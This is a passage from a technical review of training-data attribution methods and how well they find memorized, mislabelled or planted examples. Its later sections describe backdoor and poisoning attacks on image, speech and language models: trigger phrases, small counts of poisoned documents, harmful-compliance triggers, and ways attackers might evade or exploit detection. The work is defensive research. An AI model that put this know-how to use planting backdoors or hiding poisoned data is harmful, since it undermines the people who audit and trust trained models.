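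Computing the scores directly, with a standard error of 0.1, takes about a hundred training runs per image, or five million runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the data, so that they could use every network in the estimate for every image. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet. For any CIFAR-100 image, about 2,800 networks had trained on it and 1,200 had not, and the estimate is the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image.

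This estimate measures an image's average effect in datasets 30 per cent smaller than the real one, so redundant images still get partial scores. If an image appears twice and a network can classify it only after training on a copy, each copy scores about 0.3 instead of zero, because 30 per cent of the subsets lack the other copy.

Of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, 18,099 counted as memorized at a threshold of 0.25. ImageNet also had a large share of memorized images, but MNIST had few. Images with memorization scores near 0 were clear, typical members of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, removing the memorized images lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of random images, probably because most random images are easy and redundant.

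Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorized images that raised a network's chance of correctly classifying at least one test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test images in these pairs | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 1,298 |

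When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. More than 80 per cent of the pairs had a lower influence. The images in those pairs looked very similar but mostly came from different sets of photographs.

The CIFAR-100 pairs contained 964 different training images. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, roughly as much as removing 11,000 random images. Nearly all of the drop came from the test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72 to 45 per cent.

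Only about one in twenty memorized CIFAR-100 images had a large measured effect on any test image of their class. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization research, also says that rare examples all tend to have a large influence on themselves, but only some affect anything else. Ranking images by their influence on themselves, as in the TracIn test with mislabelled images, therefore gives an investigator thousands of candidates without showing which ones matter for the query.

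### Why long-tailed data reward memorization

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that accurate learning often requires memorization, even though fitting a mislabelled image doesn't improve a network's accuracy on new images. In Feldman's model, the data consist of many subpopulations, such as bees photographed from below. A few are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail. He assumes that the subpopulations are so distinct that a network can classify one accurately only after seeing a member of it.

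Suppose that 10,000 of 50,000 training images are each the only member of their subpopulation, and that each of these subpopulations makes up one in 50,000 new images. Together, they account for a fifth of new images, and a network that does not fit one-off examples loses accuracy on that fifth. A useful one-off example is statistically indistinguishable from an outlier or a mislabelled image, so a training procedure that fits the useful ones has to fit the useless ones as well.

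The high-influence pairs support this argument, since most of the affected test images depended on a single training image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples also help a network handle new combinations of rare features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far related proofs apply to typical datasets. If Feldman is right, an accurate network will also memorize one-off images that somebody has mislabelled or planted.

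### A shortcut that misses memorized images

Feldman and Zhang also tested a faster method against their memorization scores. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found 38 memorized images instead of 18,099. Most of the 457 high-influence pairs it produced showed no visual similarity.

The method failed because the frozen layers had already trained on every image. They represent a memorized image much like others in its class, so a new last layer classifies it correctly without training on it. The test accuracies also suggest that the frozen layers retained information from the images left out of retraining. Last layers retrained on 70 per cent of the data reached 75.8 per cent accuracy, practically the same as the network trained on all the data, while full networks trained on 70 per cent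 reached only 72.3 per cent.

Researchers often calculate influence functions for only the last layer of a large network, to save computation. This also treats the earlier layers as fixed, so it is likely to miss memorized examples. That would be a specification mismatch rather than an approximation error, because even an exact last-layer calculation leaves out the layers where most of the memorization happens.

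### The dispute over fragility

The original evidence that influence functions work on neural networks came from one very small network, with 2,616 parameters, that Koh and Liang trained on a tenth of MNIST. They took the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on a test image, removed each in turn, and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86, even though the network had not converged.

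Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks. For each network, they chose the test images with the highest and the median loss. They then removed, one at a time, the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on each test image. After each removal, they retrained from the existing parameters for 6 per cent of the original number of steps. The table gives the rank correlations between estimated and actual effects for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

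| Network | MNIST, highest-loss query | MNIST, median-loss query | CIFAR-10, highest-loss query | CIFAR-10, median-loss query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates mostly got worse as the networks got deeper. Weight decay helped on MNIST, but some CIFAR-10 networks did better without it. Correlations were poor on CIFAR-100 and below 0.15 on ImageNet. In the ImageNet comparison, two more passes through the full dataset, with no images removed, changed the loss on one query by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of one image among 1.2 million.

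Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, questioned some of these findings. They ran Basu and colleagues' small experiment, which used measurements of 150 iris flowers, 50 times and found that network size had no significant effect on the estimates' accuracy. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, accuracy also fell sharply in larger networks. They attributed this to the way researchers test the estimates. When they continued training a network on MNIST, the query's loss fluctuated, which suggests that the network had left the minimum where the influence function applies. They also found a rank correlation of about 0.85 both when the estimates matched the true effects well and when they matched badly.

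These tests may also be unreliable for memorized images because a network that continues from its trained parameters starts with features that the removed image helped to shape. Feldman and Zhang's last-layer experiment suggests that such features can preserve much of what the network memorized. A short continuation may therefore understate the effect of a memorized image, and an influence function could match the continuation's result but miss the effect that retraining from scratch would reveal.

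### What influence functions approximate instead

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* measured how much each of five sources contributes to the gap between influence functions and retraining. The researchers started with retraining from scratch, introduced the sources one at a time, and recorded how much the network's outputs changed at each stage. They tested image classifiers, regression networks and a small language model. For most networks, the errors from the first-order approximation and the inexact solution were at least ten times smaller than the gaps from the other three sources.

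To allow for training that had not converged, they replaced the training loss with a penalty for changing the network's predictions. With damping included, the parameters after removing example $i$ solve

$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n D_j(\theta,\hat\theta)-\frac1n L(z_i,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2.$$

This is the objective behind the proximal Bregman response function. The Bregman divergence $D_j$ measures how far the prediction for example $j$ is from the trained network's prediction. If the loss is half the squared error, $D_j$ is half the squared distance between the two predictions. The middle term pushes up the loss on the removed example, and the last term keeps the parameters close to their trained values.

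In one experiment, the researchers removed 20 random MNIST images, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three versions of the true effect. The table shows rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
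| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" concludes that influence functions accurately estimate a quantity other than the effect of retraining, and so are not fragile. It argues that this quantity, the proximal Bregman response, is often more useful, since part of the change from retraining comes only from training longer. It also reports that the proximal Bregman response can identify mislabelled examples.

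For a memorized example, though, the difference between the two questions can be very large. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, the trained prediction is $\hat y$ and the target is $t$. The removed example appears in both the first and the middle term of the objective, and its two contributions add up to

$$\tfrac12(y-\hat y)^2-\tfrac12(y-t)^2=(t-\hat y)\,y+\text{constant}.$$

The push on the prediction $y$ is therefore proportional to the residual $t-\hat y$, which is close to zero if the network has memorized the example. A small push can still move the prediction far if nothing resists it, but damping adds resistance in every direction.

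The worked example from the regression section shows how much damping matters. Without damping, the proximal Bregman response to removing the rare point is a drop of 0.990, exactly the same as retraining. With damping of 1 on the total loss, the drop is only 0.0098, and the influence function with the same damping gives 0.0049. The influence function is within a factor of two of the response it approximates, but the damped response is about 100 times smaller than the effect of leaving the point out, and the influence function's estimate is about 200 times smaller.

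The correlations in the table cannot rule out this problem, because the removed images were random and MNIST contains few memorized ones. Later work such as *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) tests its estimates of group effects against the proximal Bregman response instead of retraining. Close agreement in such a test also does not establish that a method can find memorized examples.

### Outliers at the top of every ranking

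Influence functions can also make the opposite mistake and rank unusual examples too highly. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, found the top-ranked training image for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Only 2,279 different training images ranked first, and the network gave their correct labels an average probability of just 0.43. In a logistic regression on MNIST, the average was 0.17. The same few badly fitted images ranked first for many unrelated test images.

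The cause is the opposite of the one behind the low-loss penalty. A badly fitted example has a large gradient, which implies a large change in the parameters, and that change affects many predictions at once. The effects can be real, but they are weak evidence about any particular query.

A mislabelled image can therefore rank first for many queries if the network is too small or too lightly trained to fit it, because its gradient is large. Once the network has memorized the image, the low-loss penalty can push it to the bottom of the ranking. Barshan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 24,234 parameters and classified 73 per cent of test images correctly. The top-ranked images were mostly ones the network had fit poorly, so their high rank is weak evidence that influence functions find memorized examples.

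Relative influence corrects for these outliers by asking which example changes the query's loss most for a fixed amount of change to the whole model. Barshan and colleagues proposed two versions. Writing $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$ and $I(q,i)=g_q^\top H^{-1}g_i$ for its ordinary influence on the query, they are

$$\frac{I(q,i)}{\|H^{-1}g_i\|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{I(q,i)}{\sqrt{I(i,i)}}.$$

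The first limits the change in the parameters, and the second limits the expected squared change in the loss. Both amount to a cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores the length of the training example's vector.

With relative influence, more than 8,200 different CIFAR-10 training images ranked first for at least one query, and their average probability rose above 0.9. The researchers also retrained the logistic regression without the top-ranked image for each of 100 queries. Removing the image that ordinary influence ranked first raised the query's loss by 0.0106 on average. Removing the one that relative influence ranked first raised it by about 0.0085, but had only about a tenth of the effect on the rest of the training set.

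The difference is clearer in a network that predicts the origin of surnames. For the Russian name Vasyukov, ordinary influence returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other names with the same ending.

Relative influence can help with memorized examples too. In a linear regression, $g_i=-e_ix_i$, so the size of the residual cancels from both formulas. In the worked example, the first version gives every point the same score, 0.707. The second gives the rare point 0.995 and an ordinary point 0.141, which restores the correct order without the leverage correction. But because both versions ignore the size of the residual, a rare point that the model would have predicted correctly anyway can score as high as one that changed its answer.

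### Training noise and the case for rare examples

Training noise makes even exact leave-one-out effects hard to measure in a neural network. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested how often an effect stands out from this noise. They compared networks trained with and without each image, using 150 MNIST training images in one experiment and 500 CIFAR-10 images in another. For each dataset, they took five late checkpoints from each of ten random starts, then calculated a p-value for every pair of training and test images. A small p-value means the effect is unlikely to be noise.

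The average p-value was 0.33 on MNIST and 0.69 on CIFAR-10, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Most of the noise came from the random starting parameters. When these were fixed, the MNIST average fell to 0.025, so nearly every training image had a consistent effect on nearly every test image. With random starting parameters, some pairs of training and test images still stood out from the noise in every experiment on convolutional networks, but they were rare. In the larger vision transformers, almost no pairs stood out, even with the starting parameters fixed.

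Nguyen and colleagues tested three estimates that need little compute, influence functions and two gradient-similarity scores. They averaged each estimate over the training runs, and none of the averages correlated with the average effect of retraining. The correlations were higher, but still weak, for pairs of training and test examples whose effects were distinguishable from noise. Rankings of mislabelled images also varied widely from one trained network to another.

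Nguyen and colleagues did not check whether the clear pairs involved memorized images, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of average memorization. The CIFAR-10 networks classified about 99 per cent of their training images correctly but only 38 per cent of test images. Since a left-out training image is like a test image, the average memorization score must have been about 0.6, the gap between the two accuracies. Most training images were therefore strongly memorized, yet few had a clear effect on any given test image.

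Feldman and Zhang's high-influence pairs can be distinguished from noise, at least after averaging over thousands of networks. They repeated the CIFAR-100 search with two separate sets of 2,000 networks and found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, with about 82 per cent of each list appearing in the other. Most of the affected test images also had only one strongly influential training image. On the optimistic view, tracing should be easy in such cases because the effect is large and there are hardly any competing training images.

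Koh and Liang got an encouraging result of this kind, but with logistic regression. Their model used the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these mistakes, the influence function ranked the four remaining children highest, with 30 to 40 times the influence of the next patient. The model had a separate input for childhood, whose weight few other records could constrain, and it did not have to learn its own features.

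For neural networks, the closest evidence comes from Basu and colleagues. In their table, the estimates were more accurate for the highest-loss query than for the median one in nine of eleven comparisons, with one tie. In the small MNIST network, their estimates were also much better for the most influential training images than for images at the 30th percentile of influence. Both findings favour the view that unusual cases are easier to estimate. However, the estimates at the 30th percentile differed little from one another, which makes a high correlation harder to get. The network also gets a highest-loss query badly wrong, whereas a memorized image in a high-influence pair helps the network get a similar image right.

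A direct test would compare low-compute estimates with retraining from scratch on pairs like Feldman and Zhang's, and report their accuracy separately for memorized and ordinary images. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that breaks accuracy down this way.

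## Planted digits in an image classifier

Researchers who plant training examples know which ones caused the behaviour, so they can check an influence estimate without retraining thousands of networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, hid handwritten digits among photographs and tested whether several standard methods could find them. They designed the task to be unrealistically easy, but every method did badly.

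### Zeros labelled "airplane"

The clean training set was the 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and airplanes. A network trained only on these has no basis for classifying a handwritten digit, but must still pick one of the two labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose this pair of classes from the 45 possible pairs because its misclassification rate on MNIST digits, 47.5 per cent, was the closest to 50 per cent. They then added 150 MNIST zeros labelled "airplane" and trained 30 networks from different random starts. These networks always classified test zeros as airplanes, so the 150 zeros together caused nearly all of the behaviour.

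Each method ranked the training images by their estimated influence on a randomly chosen test image of a zero. The researchers scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. For each planted image, they could calculate the share of planted images among all those ranked at or above it. The area is roughly the average of these shares. It is 1 if every planted image ranks above every clean one, and about 0.015 for a random order.

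Two of the methods, influence functions and representer points, used only the final network, and representer points used only its last layer. The other two were versions of TracIn. Checkpoint TracIn, described earlier, scores every training example at every saved checkpoint. Batch TracIn scores an example only at the training steps whose batch contained it.

No method consistently put planted zeros in its top five. Influence functions ranked frogs highest, even though they have the opposite label. Checkpoint TracIn did best, and the two TracIn versions did up to ten times better than the two final-network methods.

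### Why confident examples score low

All four methods suffer from the low-loss penalty, because they multiply an example's score by the derivative of its loss with respect to the network's output. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\,\nabla_\theta a,$$

where $a$ is the output and $\ell$ is the loss as a function of that output. For logistic loss, let $a$ be the log-odds of the correct label and $p$ its probability. Then $\ell=\log(1+e^{-a})$, and the derivative has size $1-p$. It is 0.5 for an undecided example but only 0.0001 for one that the network fits at 99.99 per cent, a 5,000-fold difference.

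The planted zeros were easy to fit, because they look nothing like the photographs and the model learns the same thing from 150 of them. Their median loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs, both during training and at the end. Gradient lengths followed the losses closely.

Hammoudeh and Lowd proved that, for models with a single output, the example with the lower loss always has the smaller derivative if the loss function meets certain conditions. The function must be smooth and curve upward everywhere, and it must either always fall as the output rises or be symmetric about zero. In the falling case, the result holds because a curve that bends upward gets flatter as it descends. The theorem covers logistic loss and squared error, and it extends, with some exceptions, to losses with many classes. It does not cover the other factor in the gradient, $\nabla_\theta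 a$, which also varies between examples.

Influence functions divide by the curvature, which could in principle remove most of the penalty, as in the logistic version of the worked example, but damping can undo this. Hammoudeh and Lowd had to tune the damping to keep their calculation from diverging, which may explain why influence functions did no better here.

Checkpoints help because the network takes time to fit the zeros confidently. At some early checkpoints, the zeros had higher loss than the photographs, so their gradients were large. A method that uses only the final network misses this period. Batch TracIn captures it unevenly. The zeros' median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third pass through the data, so two identical zeros could get very different scores depending on when their batches came up. Checkpoint TracIn avoids this by scoring all the examples at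 the same checkpoints.

A low score for a single zero may be correct. Its leave-one-out effect is probably tiny, as with the 250 identical documents considered earlier, although Hammoudeh and Lowd did not retrain without single zeros to check. Part of the failure is therefore a specification mismatch. Adding up the individual scores would not solve the problem, because if each zero scores 1/5,000 as much as an undecided photograph, all 150 together score only 3 per cent as much as that photograph.

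### Renormalized influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd's fix, renormalization, divides every gradient by its own length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to checkpoint TracIn, it gives gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

$$\mathrm{GAS}(z,q)=\sum_k \eta_k\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_k)}{\|\nabla L(z,\theta_k)\|\,\|\nabla L(q,\theta_k)\|}.$$

Each term is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, weighted by the step size $\eta_k$. Relative influence, described in the previous section, also reduces the weight of badly fitted examples, but it applies only to influence functions and requires far more computation.

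Rescaling the query's gradient matters too, because its length determines how much each checkpoint counts. Suppose the network gives both a planted zero and a test zero a probability of 50 per cent at one checkpoint and 99.99 per cent at the next. If the step sizes are equal and the output gradients have length 1 and point the same way, TracIn adds 0.25 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.00000001 for the later one, whereas GAS gives both checkpoints equal weight.

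Renormalization improved all four methods, raising the area under the curve by up to 25 times. The top five images were then consistently planted zeros, and GAS did best by a wide margin.

The strongest evidence for the diagnosis comes from a variant that divides the training gradient only by the derivative of the loss. This removes the low-loss penalty without otherwise changing the gradient's length. The variant scored 0.998 on the planted zeros, better than GAS. But GAS worked better on a language model, because the lengths of the output gradients also varied widely there.

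A layerwise version, GAS-L, rescales each layer's gradient separately. In the image network, the first and last layers held only 0.04 per cent of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so they could mask evidence from the layers between them.

### Results on four attacks

Hammoudeh and Lowd next tested the methods on four published attacks. In the speech backdoor, a burst of noise made a network misclassify a spoken digit, and in the image backdoor, a small visual pattern made a network mislabel a photograph. The text and image poisoning attacks each aimed to change the model's prediction for one chosen input. The text attack targeted RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, trained here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows the average area under the precision-recall curve when the investigator already knows the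 target.

| Attack | Planted examples | Share of training data | GAS | Checkpoint TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 21–28 | about 1% | 0.977 | 0.643 | 0.700 |
| Image backdoor | 150 | 1.5% | 0.915 | 0.519 | 0.091 |
| Text poisoning | 50 | 0.07% | 0.998 | 0.200 | 0.004 |
| Image poisoning | 50 | 0.2% | 0.898 | 0.523 | 0.112 |

GAS found nearly all the planted examples in the speech and text attacks and most in the image attacks. Using checkpoints gave an advantage except in the speech attacks, where influence functions beat checkpoint TracIn on six of the ten digit pairs.

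GAS also worked well with only the final model, which matters to an investigator who has no saved checkpoints. On four of the film reviews, GAS averaged 0.95 with the final model alone, while TracIn averaged 0.08 with all its checkpoints. The gap was smaller for image poisoning, 0.71 against 0.54. GAS did better there (0.83) with the pretrained network from before the poisoned training began. Using all the checkpoints was better still in every case.

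The fix adds almost nothing to TracIn's running time, but TracIn is already slow. Scoring the 67,000 training sentences for a single review took nearly eight hours on one graphics card, or two and a half hours per review when the researchers processed five together.

### Does rarity explain the failure?

Hammoudeh and Lowd varied the number of planted examples, and their results mostly do not fit the explanation that rarity caused the failure. If it had, smaller groups should have been harder to find. With only 10 poisoned sentences among 67,349 clean ones, GAS still scored 0.999. Checkpoint TracIn averaged 0.58 with 10 sentences and 0.32 with 50, although its results with 10 varied enormously. It also did better on the speech backdoor with 10 planted recordings (0.77) than with 30 (0.64). The low-loss penalty would explain this if extra copies help the network fit each planted example more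 confidently. Influence functions, however, improved on speech from 0.57 to 0.70 as the number of recordings rose.

All of these tests used more than one planted example. The text attack did not work reliably with fewer than 10 poisoned sentences, so the researchers left those cases out. The results therefore apply to small groups of examples that reinforce one another and do not show whether GAS would find one memorized document.

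### Finding an attack's target

An investigator may suspect tampering with the training data but not know which of the model's answers the attacker wanted to change. Hammoudeh and Lowd also used GAS to search for the targeted input. A few planted examples can change an answer only if each is unusually influential, so the targeted input should have a cluster of training examples with exceptionally high scores, while an ordinary test input has mostly weak influences.

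The procedure calculates the GAS score of every training example for each suspect test input. It then measures each score's distance from the median in units of a robust estimate of spread, because the planted examples would distort an ordinary mean and standard deviation. Finally, it ranks the test inputs by their tenth-highest score, or by their second-highest for image poisoning. An input with only one extreme score may therefore look normal, and the method is much less likely to detect an attack that uses fewer than ten planted examples (two for images), including any attack with one planted document.

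The search was nearly perfect on the text attack and both backdoors. On image poisoning, the hardest case, it ranked the true target ahead of roughly 450 other images about three-quarters of the time.

Once the procedure has a target, it deletes the training examples with the most extreme scores, retrains the network, and repeats until the network changes its answer. This stopping rule guarantees that it defeats the attack on that target, so the side effects are more informative. With GAS, it deleted an average of no more than 0.5 per cent of the clean data for any attack, and test accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Cleaning the data for one target also cut the speech backdoor's success rate on all targets from 100 to 4.7 per cent, and the image backdoor's from 90.5 to 11.9 per cent.

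The procedure can leave some of an attacker's planted data in place. In the image poisoning attack, it deleted only 65 per cent of the planted images on average before the network's answer changed.

### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who knows about GAS might try to make planted examples look uninfluential. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on image poisoning, where their method was weakest. The attempt lowered GAS's score from 0.73 to 0.68, and the target's average rank worsened from 1.16 to 1.28. Giving concealment much more weight made the attack fail most of the time. Concealment conflicts with the attack because a planted example needs gradients like the target's to change the answer, and GAS measures that similarity. The 11.5 gigabytes of memory on the researchers' graphics cards limited the attack, so a better-equipped attacker might do better.

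The clean-up step is easier to exploit. An attacker can try to make a correctly classified input look like a target, so that the procedure deletes data until the network gets that input wrong. When Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this, the procedure deleted 28 to 51 per cent of the clean data and lowered accuracy by 6 to 21 percentage points. They recommend limiting how much data it can delete before a person reviews the case. Checking the suspected target's true label first would also prevent this misuse.

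### A removal test on ordinary data

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested whether removing highly ranked examples changes a network's answers, because finding planted examples does not show that a method can measure influence in general. They pretrained networks on eight CIFAR-10 classes, then trained them further to tell the other two apart. Their queries were test images that such networks misclassified 10 to 20 per cent of the time. For each query, they removed each method's top-ranked training images and trained 20 new networks from the pretrained parameters. They then counted how often these networks misclassified the query, which should happen more often when the ranking is better.

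Every renormalized method did at least as well as its original version at every fraction of data removed. GAS-L did best overall, though GAS did slightly better when a large share of the data was removed. Renormalized influence functions did about as well as GAS until about 5 per cent of the data was removed, then stopped improving. All the methods except representer points beat random removal, so the original estimates contained useful information about ordinary images.

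This test supports renormalization more directly than the attacks do, because it measures the effect of removing the examples. But like the attacks, it concerns groups of examples, and the borderline queries probably depended on many ordinary images. It also compares only rankings, so it doesn't show whether the scores predict the size of any change.

### What renormalization discards

Hammoudeh and Lowd accept that examples with large gradients change the model more, but argue that existing estimates rely too heavily on gradient length.

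In the worked example from the regression section, the ordinary influence function ranked the rare point last, although its true effect was 0.990 and an ordinary point's was 0.0204. Renormalizing the gradients corrects the ranking, with estimates of 0.990 for the rare point and 0.0200 for an ordinary one. This works because renormalization in effect replaces the trained model's residual with 1, which is about how far off the model would be on either kind of point if it hadn't trained on it.

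If the rare point's target is changed from 1 to 0.01, a model trained without the point would still predict 0, which is now nearly right, so the true effect of removing the point falls to 0.0099. The renormalized estimate stays at 0.990, a hundred times too large, because, like relative influence, it does not depend on the size of the residual. An investigator using it would probably get false alarms from rare documents that had almost no effect on what the model learned.

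GAS does not correct for curvature, so it gives every point in this example the same score, 0.707. It works best when the planted examples share a distinctive gradient direction with the query, as images with the same backdoor trigger or a set of similar digits would. When a memorized document shares only part of its content with the query, its gradient may point in a rather different direction, which renormalization does not change.

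### Later evidence

The benefit of rescaling carries over to very large searches. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* found it critical to performance in tracing facts through pretraining text. Without it, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages, because long passages tend to have large gradients. (Rescaling has a side effect of its own on short sentences.)

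Other researchers now routinely use cosine similarity. *Influcoder* (2026), which trains a small model to imitate influence rankings, uses it to avoid giving too much weight to examples with large gradients, and *Select or Project?* (2026) gives much the same reason. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) chose it partly because Hanawa and colleagues found in 2021 that, of the methods they compared, it best met three minimal requirements for explanations based on similar examples. These choices add little evidence about rare examples.

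One direct comparison suggests that gradient length is useful at some stages of training. *CompassPlay* (2026) trains a language model on practice problems whose gradients align with a reference gradient. Early in training, scoring problems by the dot product, which includes length, gave better results on unfamiliar kinds of test problem than scoring them by cosine similarity, which ignores it. Cosine similarity overtook the dot product around step 160 and finished 2 to 3 percentage points ahead. The comparison used only one run per scoring method.

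Giving all gradients the same length also doesn't remove other causes of misleading scores. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), a study of attribution in music generators, notes that an example can score highly for many outputs because its gradient lies close to the direction those outputs' gradients share, whatever its length. In language models, that shared direction may reflect the form of the text. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found that the similarity between two gradients depends on the format of the answer, not the content of the task. An investigator looking for the source of a dangerous answer could therefore get harmless documents with the same layout.

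The least favourable evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own responses. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) rewarded a small language model early in training for answering one nonsense word with another. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the rewarded responses and retraining made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent, while removing random responses had no effect. The rewarded responses therefore helped cause the behaviour, and a good method should identify them.

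Nautiyal first used GAS to look for the training steps that contained rewarded responses. GAS had a precision of 0.38 to 0.42, against about 0.09 by chance, but the unnormalized dot product gave the same figures to three decimal places. Ranking the steps by gradient length alone, without the query, matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. In this kind of training, a group of responses that all earn the same reward produces no gradient, and the planted rewards created differences within groups. Gradient length therefore identified the steps that had changed the model, but neither it nor GAS could identify which responses within a step were responsible.

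Nautiyal then scored individual responses newly generated from a saved checkpoint. The measure was how often a response containing the planted word outranked one without it, so 0.5 is chance. After a correction for fluency, GAS scored between 0.49 and 0.63 across the three runs, and gradient length alone scored between 0.52 and 0.74. With a fresh set of responses from one of the models, the GAS result changed from better than chance to indistinguishable from chance.

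The planted word's gradient by itself aligned with the query in all three runs, provided that Nautiyal built the query from the word's actual uses in the model's responses. The word's few tokens contribute little to the gradient of a whole response, and rescaling that gradient does not separate their contribution from the rest.

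## Poisoned documents in language-model training

The planted zeros made up about 1.5 per cent of Hammoudeh and Lowd's training images. An attacker can change a language model's behaviour with a far smaller share of its training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. The documents were designed to teach a simple backdoor, in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaves normally otherwise.

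Models of every size were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that number of tokens per parameter. The experiment used three random seeds for each of 24 combinations, for a total of 72 models.

Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

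The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the training data in two other settings. In one, the researchers resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on that attack.

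These backdoors are all simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether those from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that a small number of poisoned documents is enough only if they get through the filtering of web text, and introduces a method for measuring how much injected content does.

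### Why exact leave-one-out effects miss the attack

Comparing models trained with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents comes close to a removal experiment. The backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, so removing 150 of the 250 would probably have eliminated it, while removing half of the 500 would have left it working. In Anthropic's charts for the two largest models, output after the trigger stays normal until the model has seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, then degrades steeply.

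A model that has seen 250 poisoned documents is well past that point. As with the 250 identical documents considered earlier, removing one probably changes almost nothing, so even exact leave-one-out effects would not reveal the attack. Souly and colleagues did not test this by retraining with one document removed.

Datamodels might do better on the poisoned documents than on identical copies. A random half of the training data would contain about 125 of the 250 poisoned documents, which is close to the number at which the backdoor appears, so only some of the retrained models would have the backdoor. Measuring this would require pretraining the model many times.

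### Ten copies of the rare point

The regression with two features shows the same problem if the rare point appears ten times instead of once. Feature B's parameter is then 10/10.01, or 0.999. Removing one copy changes it to 9/9.01, which lowers the prediction for the query by only 0.00011. Removing all ten copies lowers the prediction by 0.999.

| Points removed | True drop in prediction | Sum of influence estimates | Sum with leverage correction |
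|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the rare point | 0.00011 | 0.00010 | 0.00011 |
| All ten copies | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 |
| One ordinary point, target 1 | 0.0204 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |
| Ten ordinary points, target 1 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.204 |

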